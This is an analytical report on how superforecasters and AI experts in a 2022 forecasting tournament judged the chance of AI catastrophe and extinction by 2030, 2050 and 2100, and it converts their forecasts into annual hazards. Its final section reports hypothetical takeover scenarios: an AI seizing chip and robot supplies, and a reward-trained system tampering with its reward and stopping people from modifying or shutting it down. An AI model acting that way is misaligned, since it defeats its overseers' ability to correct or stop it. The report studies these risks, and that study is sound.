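# When forecasters expect an AI catastrophe: probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100

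## What the forecasters were asked

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by some date. Several of the best-known forecasts give a single probability for a distant date. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, estimated a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential by about 2120. A single figure doesn't show how the risk is spread over time. Almost all of Ord's 10% could fall in the 2030s, or almost all of it after 2080.

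The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make predictions more accurate, has twice asked forecasters how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2030, 2050 and 2100. In 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), it asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In 2026 it put a very similar question to its standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Interpreting either set of answers depends a good deal on the exact question and on what the organisers paid people to get right.

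### The tournament and its 169 forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, and his research team ran the XPT from June to October 2022. In the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers told applicants they would compete on the accuracy of their forecasts and on how persuasively they explained them.

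Of the 169 people who took part, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some of the institute's forum posts swap these figures. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI-risk results with the institute, first gives 80 superforecasters but later reports a sample of 88 superforecasters on the AI questions, so the figure of 80 cannot be right.

The superforecasters had earned the name in earlier tournaments, on questions that mostly resolved within two years. Some of the experts knew about nuclear weapons or pandemics, some about existential risk in general, and only about 30 counted as AI experts. Those 30 are not a representative sample of the AI profession. Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted from the full results that about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement much concerned with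 existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts who signed up for something so odd were unusually open to odd conclusions. That is a reasonable worry, but nobody has tested it.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether scientific progress is worth its dangers, describes the four stages. Participants began by forecasting alone. They then joined a group made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and discussions and could revise once more. Participants gave their own probabilities throughout, but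 each team wrote a joint summary of its members' arguments. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the whole process.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side towards the other. The format may have contributed, as one participant recalled that replies to a comment often took more than a week, by which time the thinking behind the forecast was largely forgotten.

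### Catastrophe and extinction

The organisers asked forecasters about two AI outcomes. The first was an AI catastrophe, meaning that AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, counted against the population when those five years began. The second was that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Forecasters gave the probability of each outcome by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

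A forecast of catastrophe therefore includes extinction, because the population could hardly fall from eight billion to 5,000 by 2100 without more than a tenth of people dying within some five-year period. The tournament had no separate question about sub-extinction catastrophe, which leaves at least 5,000 people alive, so getting its probability requires subtracting the extinction forecast from the catastrophe forecast.

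The five-year window excludes slow harm. In a world of eight billion people, the threshold is 800 million deaths. If an AI-designed virus killed 500 million people in one year and 400 million two years later, the event would count because all 900 million deaths would fall within one window. If the same number died at an even pace over fifteen years, the event would not count, because no window would contain more than 300 million deaths.

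Hadshar's summary gives only a short version of the AI catastrophe question. The more detailed rules below come from the tournament's parallel question about nuclear weapons, which has the same threshold, window and deadlines. They probably also applied to the AI question, but this is an assumption. One rule is that the five-year window must close before the deadline, so a disaster that began in 2029 and passed the 10% mark only in 2032 would count toward the 2050 answer.

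Under another rule, nuclear weapons count as the cause of an event if it would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" their substantial involvement in the year before it. Deaths in a nuclear winter count, as well as those the weapons cause directly. The organisers suggested imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. If the deaths would have been about as likely anyway, the weapons were not the cause.

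If an AI early-warning system falsely reports an attack and a government fires its missiles in response, the deaths count as caused by AI, because the war would not have happened without the system. They do not count if the government had already decided to strike, since the false alarm then made no difference. A war started by a false alarm would also count under the nuclear question, so adding up the tournament's separate risks counts some disasters twice. A panel of experts decides cases on which reasonable people disagree.

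### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, using a scoring rule that penalizes forecasters for the gap between the probability they gave and what happened. One common rule, the Brier score, squares that gap, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Under this rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they really believe.

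The XPT kept to this method for questions with deadlines up to 2030, with prizes for accuracy due after 2024 and after 2030. Even for those questions, the method barely separates forecasts of catastrophe. If no AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, a forecaster who gave it a 0.01% chance gets a Brier penalty of 0.00000001, and one who gave it 1% gets 0.0001. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 100, but their scores differ by only about one ten-thousandth of a point.

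Forecasts for 2050 and 2100 can't be scored for decades, and no one could be rewarded for correctly forecasting extinction. For these questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had set out shortly before the tournament. In the pure form of the method, organisers randomly split skilled forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's forecasts, so the predictions can be scored within days. In the XPT, participants gave their own forecast for each long-run question and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those whose predictions came closest got the highest reciprocal scores.

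Karger and colleagues use game theory to argue that skill at predicting other people's opinions can be informative about 2100. If one team expects the other to think hard and answer honestly, its best prediction of the other's answer is its own best estimate of the truth. When both teams reason this way, neither can gain by doing something else, so the game is in equilibrium. But the game has other equilibria. For example, two teams that lazily answered 5% to every question would predict each other perfectly. The method therefore depends on how well its ground rules make collusion and low-effort guessing impractical. Its inventors class it as a silver standard, an imperfect substitute for the gold standard of checking forecasts against events. They also proposed asking forecasters to predict both the other team's answer and the event itself on the same questions, so that the early scores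 could eventually be compared with scores based on what happened.

The XPT gives some reason for caution about reciprocal scoring. Superforecasters beat experts at it, but Hadshar notes that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their high scores may partly reflect how well they know each other. Reciprocal scoring also rewards forecasters for predicting other people's answers, while their own forecasts for 2100 earn nothing directly. The organisers did add bonuses for participants who combined accurate predictions of others with persuasive written reasons.

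### Cumulative probability and annual hazard

Every XPT forecast of catastrophe is a cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens at any time up to the deadline. A cumulative probability cannot fall when the deadline is later, so a forecaster may give a higher figure for 2100 than for 2030 simply because the period is seventy years longer, without expecting the world to become more dangerous.

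The annual hazard separates the two. It is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If P₁ is the cumulative probability at the start of a period, P₂ the cumulative probability at its end, and n the number of years between, then the average hazard h is

h = 1 − ((1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁))^(1/n)

The fraction is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe during the period, given that none happened before it. Taking the root gives the chance for each year, assuming that chance is the same every year. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* applies this kind of conversion to another tournament question, whether a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

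| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | To 2030 | To 2050 | To 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, cumulative | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, average per year since the previous date | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Biosecurity experts, cumulative | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Biosecurity experts, average per year since the previous date | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |

The superforecasters' cumulative probability rises sixteenfold between 2030 and 2100, but their annual hazard hardly changes. The experts' cumulative probability also rises throughout, but most of the increase comes by 2050, after which their annual hazard falls to a seventh of its earlier level. Because there were only 14 of these experts, this pattern is more an illustration than a finding. The way a total probability is divided over successive periods is its time profile, which cumulative figures alone tend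 to hide. Converting them to annual hazards gives only an average for each period, so it cannot show whether the risk is concentrated in, say, the late 2040s.

### Medians and very small numbers

The group figures are medians, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. Forecasts of rare disasters are so lopsided that the mean mostly reflects the views of a few people. If five forecasters answer 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is 4.2%, almost entirely because of the 20% answer. Medians also have a decent record. On the 38 XPT questions with known outcomes by mid-2025, the median forecast beat individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* But those questions covered things like AI benchmarks and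 the price of hydrogen, and none concerned the death of a tenth of humanity.

Arithmetic on median forecasts can give a number that matches no forecaster's view. The person with the median forecast for 2030 may not have the median forecast for 2100, and the median for catastrophe minus the median for extinction is not necessarily the median forecast of a catastrophe that falls short of extinction.

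Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit, and no way of combining answers can fix that. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". In a survey of the general public, estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold when the question used odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed, because experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter for a forecast such as 0.01%, which is far below the percentages people ordinarily use.

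### AGI and transformative AI

Much of the argument about early risk turns on when very capable AI arrives, and here labels can mislead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most work. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The two sound like near neighbours. In a survey that participants filled in after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers defined them as follows:

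| | AGI | TAI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or AI powers a comparably profound transformation | World output in some year is more than 15% above the highest output of any earlier year |
| Superforecasters' median chance by 2070 | 13% | 3.8% |
| AI experts' median chance by 2070 | 20% | 15% |

The definition of AGI is mainly about what machines can do, while TAI is defined by measured economic growth. That growth is compared with the highest earlier year so that a rebound from a slump doesn't count. A forecaster can believe that AI could do everyone's job but that the world economy would still not grow by 15% in a year. The superforecasters evidently thought this was possible, since they gave AGI more than three times the probability they gave TAI.

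During the tournament itself, forecasters also predicted when "advanced AI", a third label, would arrive. It meant a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median date as 2060. So the group thought "advanced AI" as likely as not by 2060 but AGI quite unlikely by 2070.

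The later survey also contains a contradiction. It included a question on whether world output would pass the same 15% mark by 2100, and the superforecasters' median answer was 3%, lower than their 3.8% for TAI by 2070, although the later deadline allows thirty more years for the same event. The AI experts' median fell from 15% by 2070 to 5% by 2100. Taking medians cannot produce these drops if everyone in a group gives the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, so some respondents contradicted themselves.

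## The 2022 forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

When the tournament closed, the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01%, or 1 chance in 10,000. The AI experts' median was 35 times as high, though still well under 1%. Hadshar gives the medians for all three deadlines:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
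| AI experts (30 people) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Some other estimates for 2100 fall between the two groups. Hadshar cites a 3.99% chance from the forecasting site Metaculus that an AI failure kills more than a tenth of humanity, and a 5% chance from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that a superintelligent AI kills a billion people. The tournament's three deadlines also indicate roughly when its forecasters thought the danger would come.

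### From deadlines to yearly rates

The organisers accepted no new forecasts after 31 October 2022, so the first period effectively starts with 2023. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, counted seven years for the pathogen rates by subtracting 2023 from 2030. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, counted 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100, which implies eight years to the end of 2030. Eight is the better count because the pathogen question specified the end of 2030, and the AI question probably did too. Using seven would raise the early hazards by about a seventh and would not change the later ones.

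The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe from 2023 to 2030 was 0.01%. That averages 0.00125% a year over the eight years, or about 1 in 80,000.

The chance of no catastrophe by 2050 is 99.27%. Dividing that by 99.99%, the chance of no catastrophe by 2030, gives a 99.28% chance of avoiding one from 2031 to 2050 if none happened earlier. The twentieth root is about 0.99964, so the annual hazard for those years is 0.036%, or 1 in 2,800.

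For 2051 to 2100, dividing 97.87% by 99.27% in the same way gives 98.59%. The fiftieth root of that is about 0.99972, so the annual hazard is about 0.028%, or 1 in 3,500.

The AI experts' medians leave a 99.65% chance of no catastrophe in the first period, 95.33% in the second and 92.63% in the third, each assuming none earlier. Taking the same roots completes the table:

| Average annual hazard of an AI catastrophe | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
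|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |

Simple subtraction would have been nearly accurate for the superforecasters, whose probabilities are tiny, but it would have understated the experts' risk after 2050. The experts' cumulative median rises by 7 percentage points after that year, but they had already given a 5% chance of a catastrophe by then, so the risk for a world that reaches 2051 without one is 7.4%.

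In Clancy's model, extinction or an economy transformed by AI would end the period in which engineered pandemics are a threat. Clancy also adjusted for the chance that one of these came first, which raised the biosecurity experts' pathogen forecast for 2100 from 10.25% to 14.62%. Making the same adjustment by removing futures with a transformed economy would make no sense for AI catastrophe, because many forecasters would expect the danger to arise in those futures.

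### How late the risk falls

Eight of the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 fall before the end of 2030, so if the annual risk were constant, about 10% of the total risk would fall in that period. The share is only 0.5% in the superforecasters' median forecasts and 3% in the experts'.

| Share of the risk to 2100 | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10% | 26% | 64% |
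| Superforecasters, AI | 0.5% | 34% | 66% |
| AI experts, AI | 3% | 39% | 58% |

If each group had kept its total for 2100 but assumed a constant hazard, the superforecasters' median for 2030 would have been 0.22%, which is 22 times their actual median. The experts' would have been 1.3%, almost four times their actual median.

Compared with a constant hazard, both groups put less risk in the 2020s and more in 2031–2050, the period when the hazard is highest in both groups' forecasts. The superforecasters put 66% of the risk after 2050, almost exactly the share a constant hazard would imply, while the experts put less than that share there.

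That peak isn't very reliable. If the superforecasters' median for 2050 had been 0.62% instead of 0.73%, their hazard would have been the same before and after 2050. The same would be true for the experts if their median had been 3.8% instead of 5%. People like round numbers, and that preference could account for much of the experts' peak. Clancy had a similar worry about the pathogen rates, where most of the changes between periods were much smaller than the standard deviation of the medians. In one of Clancy's experiments, a deliberately pessimistic set of round forecasts, 5%, 10% and 25%, gave a yearly pathogen rate that fell by more than half after 2030 and then almost doubled after 2050, and it's hard to think of a reason why the risk from pathogens would change that way.

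The evidence for the low start is much stronger. The superforecasters' median for 2030 would have had to be 0.21%, about 21 times what it was, for their early hazard to match their hazard in 2031–2050. The experts' median would have had to be 1.5%, about four times what it was. Rounding can't easily explain a 21-fold gap, although a general difficulty with very small probabilities might explain some of it. The evidence is weaker for the experts, because there were only 30 of them and a fourfold gap is not very large.

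The calculation also makes the hazard rise on 1 January 2031 because one of the deadlines falls then, though forecasters could have given the same answers without expecting a rise on that date. For the same problem with pathogens, Clancy assumed that the early rate continued until some year between 2030 and 2050 and then jumped. A later jump requires a higher new rate, since fewer years remain to reach the total risk forecast for 2050. Clancy chose 2038 for the superforecasters, with the yearly pathogen rate doubling from 0.04% to 0.08%.

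If the AI hazard jumps at the start of 2041, the method gives an annual hazard of 0.07% for 2041–2050 from the superforecasters' medians and 0.43% from the experts'. Both rates are nearly double the corresponding averages for 2031–2050. The medians fit a steady hazard over the whole twenty years equally well.

### The same superforecasters on nuclear war

Superforecasters may have given low probabilities of an AI catastrophe by the early dates out of habit. They are used to questions on which nothing dramatic happens, so perhaps they give very small probabilities to any disaster with a near deadline. Their forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe are a good check on this, since the two questions ran in parallel.

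| Superforecasters' medians | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

The nuclear medians convert to annual hazards of 0.063%, 0.067% and 0.045%. The highest is one and a half times the lowest, compared with 29 times for AI. About 12% of the century's nuclear risk falls before the end of 2030, slightly more than it would under a constant hazard. The superforecasters were evidently willing to give a near-term disaster a substantial probability when they thought the means to cause it already existed.

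Their median forecasts for natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, were 0.0026% by 2030, 0.015% by 2050 and 0.05% by 2100. That is about 0.0003% a year before 2031, 0.0006% a year over the next twenty years and 0.0007% a year after that. Asteroid impacts should not become twice as frequent in 2031, so the doubling is probably noise or a tendency to give lower probabilities for near deadlines. If the same tendency affected the AI forecasts, it would explain a factor of two in the 29-fold rise in annual risk.

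The superforecasters' nuclear hazard also falls after 2050, by a third, compared with only about a fifth for their AI hazard. This weakens explanations for the fall in AI hazard that are specific to AI. Some superforecasters may have expected a safer world in general, or they may have raised their answers too little for the extra fifty years, and either would produce a decline unrelated to AI.

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but slightly less than twice as likely by 2100. As a share of the probability they gave to a catastrophe from any cause, AI rises from about 1% by 2030 to 19% by 2050 and 24% by 2100. They forecast that overall probability in a separate question, so the individual risks need not add up to it exactly.

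### How far apart the groups were

The experts' median was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 7 times for 2050 and 6 times for 2100. But the gap in percentage points grew from 0.34 for 2030 to 4.3 for 2050 and 9.9 for 2100, so whether the two groups disagreed more about the near future or the distant one depends on the measure.

Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. They took this as a sign that people search more freely for evidence supporting their own side when embarrassing feedback is far off. The widening gap in percentage points between the two groups seems to fit this pattern. Measured by the ratio of their forecasts, however, the groups seem to have differed most about the present decade.

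For decisions about prevention, the difference in percentage points is usually a better guide than the ratio. If a safety measure would halve the risk, its benefit is 0.17 points larger by 2030 under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters', and almost 5 points larger by 2100. The ratio better shows how much the groups' views differed, but small changes in very low forecasts can alter it greatly. If the superforecasters' median for 2030 had been 0.05%, which most people would also read as "very unlikely", the ratio would have been 7, the same as for 2050.

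Years without an AI catastrophe will provide little evidence about which group's probabilities were right. If someone in 2022 thought the two groups equally likely to be right, their confidence in the superforecasters should rise to only 50.1% if no catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, 51.1% if none happens by 2050, and 52.7% if none happens by 2100. The changes are small because both groups expected no catastrophe, with even the experts giving an 88% chance of none by 2100. A catastrophe by the end of 2030 would be much stronger evidence, favouring the experts' probability by 35 to 1.

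Other evidence can tell sooner. The groups also made predictions about AI capabilities, and those have started to resolve.

### Extinction and the catastrophes short of it

Extinction forecasts were much lower than catastrophe forecasts, especially for 2030. Subtracting them leaves a rough figure for sub-extinction catastrophe.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
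| Superforecasters, catastrophe minus extinction | 0.0099% | 0.70% | 1.75% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts, catastrophe minus extinction | 0.33% | 3.9% | 9% |

Figures obtained by subtracting medians can be a long way from the group's actual median for sub-extinction catastrophe. Imagine three forecasters:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
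| First forecaster | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Second forecaster | 2% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Third forecaster | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Median | 2% | 0.9% | 1.9% |

Subtracting the medians gives 1.1%, but the median of the three people's own figures for sub-extinction catastrophe is 1.9%. The first forecaster thinks nearly every catastrophe would be an extinction and the second thinks hardly any would, and subtracting the medians mixes their views. The tournament has a further small mismatch, because 30 AI experts answered the catastrophe question and 29 answered the extinction question.

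For 2030 this hardly matters to the superforecasters' figure. Their median for extinction is a hundredth of their median for catastrophe, so almost any way of combining the answers would attribute nearly all the risk by 2030 to catastrophes short of extinction. The experts' ratio for 2030 is higher but still small, at about 6%.

Between 2031 and 2050, extinction accounts for 4% of the increase in the superforecasters' median probability of catastrophe and 23% of the increase in the experts'. After 2050, it accounts for 25% and 27%, respectively. If these rough figures can be trusted, the groups differed greatly on how often an AI catastrophe before 2050 would cause human extinction but hardly at all on how often a later one would, though they still disagreed about how likely any such catastrophe was.

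In the superforecasters' forecasts, the annual risk of extinction is about 0.00001% up to 2030, 0.0015% from then until 2050, and 0.007% for the rest of the century. Their annual risk of catastrophe as a whole, by contrast, falls after 2050. In the experts' forecasts, the annual risk of extinction is highest in 2031–2050, at about 0.05%, and then falls to about 0.04%.

That steep rise is a reason for care with any single yearly figure for the century. Grilo spread each person's extinction forecast for 2100 evenly over 78 years and found a median of 0.013% a year for AI, with both groups pooled and answers of exactly zero left out. As a summary of the total this is fine, but as a forecast for 2027 it would be about a thousand times the superforecasters' own early hazard. (Seven of Grilo's 163 forecasters did answer exactly zero for AI extinction, six of them superforecasters. Grilo supposes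 they meant "astronomically low".)

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030, with a nuclear median of 0.001%. They thought AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050 (0.03% against 0.01%) and five times as likely by 2100 (0.38% against 0.074%). Hadshar describes these later gaps as roughly an order of magnitude, which somewhat overstates them. The superforecasters still thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

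The 2100 cutoff may also have left out much of the risk that many superforecasters saw. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked for the chance of human extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so two-thirds of the risk they saw came after 2100. The AI experts' medians were 6% and 7%, so they expected most of the danger within a few decades of AGI. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the tournament's, because the survey question didn't require AI to be the cause and only some participants replied (78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts). They still suggest that the superforecasters expected the danger to develop slowly even after AGI arrived.

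### The people who best predicted others

Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of each group that did best at reciprocal scoring, the contest in predicting other people's answers. Readers might give these participants' forecasts more weight.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
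| All superforecasters (88 people) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Top-scoring AI experts (5 people) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| All AI experts (30 people) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The top scorers gave lower probabilities than their groups for every deadline. Among superforecasters, the difference was tenfold for 2030 but small for 2100. The difference was large for all three years among experts, and the top-scoring experts' median for 2050 was lower than the median for all superforecasters.

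Their extinction forecasts follow the same pattern, except that the top-scoring superforecasters matched the superforecasters as a whole for 2030. They gave 0.0001% for 2030, 0.002% for 2050 and 0.088% for 2100. The five experts gave 0.0003%, 0.08% and 0.24%.

Among the top scorers, neither the superforecasters' nor the experts' annual hazard for catastrophe peaks in 2031–2050. The superforecasters' rises from 0.0001% through 2030 to 0.023% in 2031–2050 and 0.028% in 2051–2100. The experts' rises from 0.004% to 0.024% and then 0.051%, so 83% of their risk to 2100 falls after 2050. These figures support the low early risk in the full groups' profiles, but not the mid-century peak.

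However, five people's answers are very little evidence. Their median is just one person's answer, the third in order. If the five were drawn at random from a larger pool, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all of them fall on the same side of the pool's median, so even the full range from their lowest answer to their highest gives only about 94% confidence of containing it. With sixteen people, the range from the fifth answer to the twelfth would give about 92% confidence while leaving out the four lowest and four highest answers. The doubling of the experts' hazard after 2050 could easily disappear if one or two of the five had answered differently.

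Choosing people this way is also circular. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Anyone who did that lost points, so the top scorers were bound to include fewer of the most worried participants, whether or not the worry was justified. This may explain part of the difference between the top scorers and everyone else.

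Hadshar cites some evidence that people who are good at reciprocal scoring also tend to be accurate on short-range questions. This would be a better argument for the top scorers' forecasts if people who were more accurate on short-range questions also gave lower forecasts of long-term risk. So far, the Forecasting Research Institute has found almost no such relationship. It compared participants' accuracy on the questions resolved by mid-2025 with their forecasts of risk by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero.

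## Reasons given in 2022 for low or high early risk

The superforecasters' medians imply a yearly risk of AI catastrophe that is almost zero until 2030 and about 29 times higher over the next twenty years. The teams' written summaries of their members' arguments help explain the increase. Hadshar groups the arguments from all the teams by topic, such as whether advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would have the means to kill so many people, and whether humans would let it control anything important. Neither the teams nor Hadshar sorted the arguments by deadline. The division below, into arguments about when a catastrophe becomes possible and arguments about whether one would then happen, is this report's own, and a few arguments fit both groups.

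An argument that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe at all usually lowers the forecast for every deadline by the same factor. For example, if only one hostile AI in fifty could kill a tenth of humanity, the forecasts for 2030 and 2100 both shrink fiftyfold, and the ratio between them stays the same. A forecaster who expects the risk to start near zero and then climb has to think that AI itself will change or that some obstacle will weaken with time.

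The written reasons are imperfect evidence of why people chose their numbers. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that research assistants had condensed about a million words of discussion of AI risk, and the resulting lists don't show how many people believed each argument. Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes, so participants had some incentive to write whatever would persuade.

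### Arguments about when

One team, writing about extinction, gave the main argument for low early risk: "a catastrophe at this magnitude would likely only occur if we have AGI", and many experts doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. At least five of the nine teams recorded some version of this doubt. Their doubts were about deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, which some members thought had limits that more data and computing power could not remove. One team expected AGI to need "at least one and probably a few" paradigm shifts, and added that the date of a scientific breakthrough is extremely hard to predict.

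If breakthroughs are that unpredictable, one could come in 2027 as easily as in 2057, so the low forecast for 2030 depends heavily on how many are needed. Suppose, for illustration, that breakthroughs arrive at random from 2023 on, once every ten years on average. If AGI needs only one, the chance of having it by the end of 2030 is 55%. If it needs three, the chance is 5% by 2030, 53% by 2050 and 98% by 2100. The chance rises slowly at first and then steeply, much like the superforecasters' risk forecasts, only if AGI needs several breakthroughs.

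Other members expected limits on money or data to slow progress. One team cited a note from the research group AI Impacts, which implied that if spending on the largest training runs kept growing at its recent rate, it would exceed the budgets of even the biggest companies by 2023 or 2024. The same team thought training data would be a problem, since most human behaviour has never been digitised. Another team pointed out that exponential growth looks the same whether or not it is about to level off. That is true, but it adds uncertainty in both directions, so it can't by itself justify a forecast close to zero.

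One team expected attacks to slow AGI's development and perhaps at times reverse it. It listed poisoned training data, sabotage of server farms and theft of computing power by cryptocurrency miners. But a powerful system that outsiders can hijack is also dangerous, so the net effect on early risk isn't obvious.

Several teams also mentioned the poor record of past predictions, usually citing the inventor Ray Kurzweil as someone who had expected too much too soon. This record seems to have mattered to the forecasters. A reader of Hadshar's summary quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, who recalled that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. McCluskey thought the field had switched from decades of overstating its progress to understating it, and conceded that it would be unusual for any industry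 to switch so quickly.

The argument depends on which predictions one counts. Long-range predictions of AGI had mostly been too early, but recent short-range predictions about AI benchmarks had been too late. One team cited a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind whose 2022 results showed more progress than forecasters had predicted on most benchmarks, and less on the only one related to safety. Another noted that Metaculus's date for a weak form of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022. A third replied that AI for specific tasks had beaten expert predictions but is not AGI. That was a fair reply in 2022, but the short-range pattern continued. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress on the questions resolved by mid-2025, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that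 every group of forecasters it reviewed had moved its AGI dates closer.

Those who expected AGI sooner relied on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that bigger models and more computing power will be enough to produce AGI without further theoretical breakthroughs. They pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to. One member named four systems from 2022 and thought most machine learning researchers ten years earlier would have given very low odds to any of them existing by then.

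They also argued that progress could become sudden, because an AI about as capable as its designers could improve its own design, and the improved version could do so again. One forecaster guessed that this loop would start after 5 to 15 more orders of magnitude of computing power, or the equivalent in better algorithms. If computing power and algorithms together improved tenfold every eighteen months from 2022, the loop would start between 2030 and 2045. So a forecaster could expect explosive self-improvement, and a steep rise in risk once it began, and still give very low odds of a catastrophe by 2030.

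### Arguments about whether

Many of the logistical objections were about extinction. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand live in tribes without contact with the outside world. Even an AI that wanted humanity out of the way would gain nothing by hunting them down. These are good reasons for the superforecasters to have rated extinction by 2030 a hundred times less likely than catastrophe. They have little bearing on the risk of catastrophe, because 800 million people could die even if all these remote groups survived.

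One team did apply the argument to catastrophe, saying that killing a tenth of humanity was a high bar and that the logistics would make it very unlikely. Yet the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 0.5% chance of killing that many people by 2030, so they must have thought existing technology could do it, but doubted that AI would be the cause.

Human resistance is a better argument for expecting less risk early than late, although the teams offered it as a reason why catastrophe might never happen. One team imagined an AI trying to take control of semiconductor supplies, mines and robot factories while the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan tried to stop it. Such a takeover would be slow and visible. A pandemic, or a nuclear exchange that is over in hours, would leave much less time to fight back. But in the 2020s an AI would still depend on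 power stations and chip factories that people run and could shut down. Resistance becomes harder as machines take over more of that work.

The same is true of the argument that humans won't hand over control. Some members expected that a person would always remain in the loop and that regulation would follow once AI became a risk. Others thought regulation was impossible, or expected people to give AI systems more and more responsibility because it was efficient and convenient. The disagreement is mostly about the long run, because a gradual handover would leave little under AI control by 2030.

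The sceptics argued that an AI would have no reason to harm anyone and might find more resources in space than on Earth. One team's AI expert replied that a system trained to earn a reward would usually find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it as intended. People who noticed would want to modify the system or shut it down, and it could protect its reward only by preventing them. On this account, the system would cause harm by pursuing its goal, without any ill will. In another team's example, an AI told to stop metal from corroding might remove oxygen from the atmosphere. Both scenarios require a system far more capable than any that existed in 2022, so they add to the risk only once such a system arrives.

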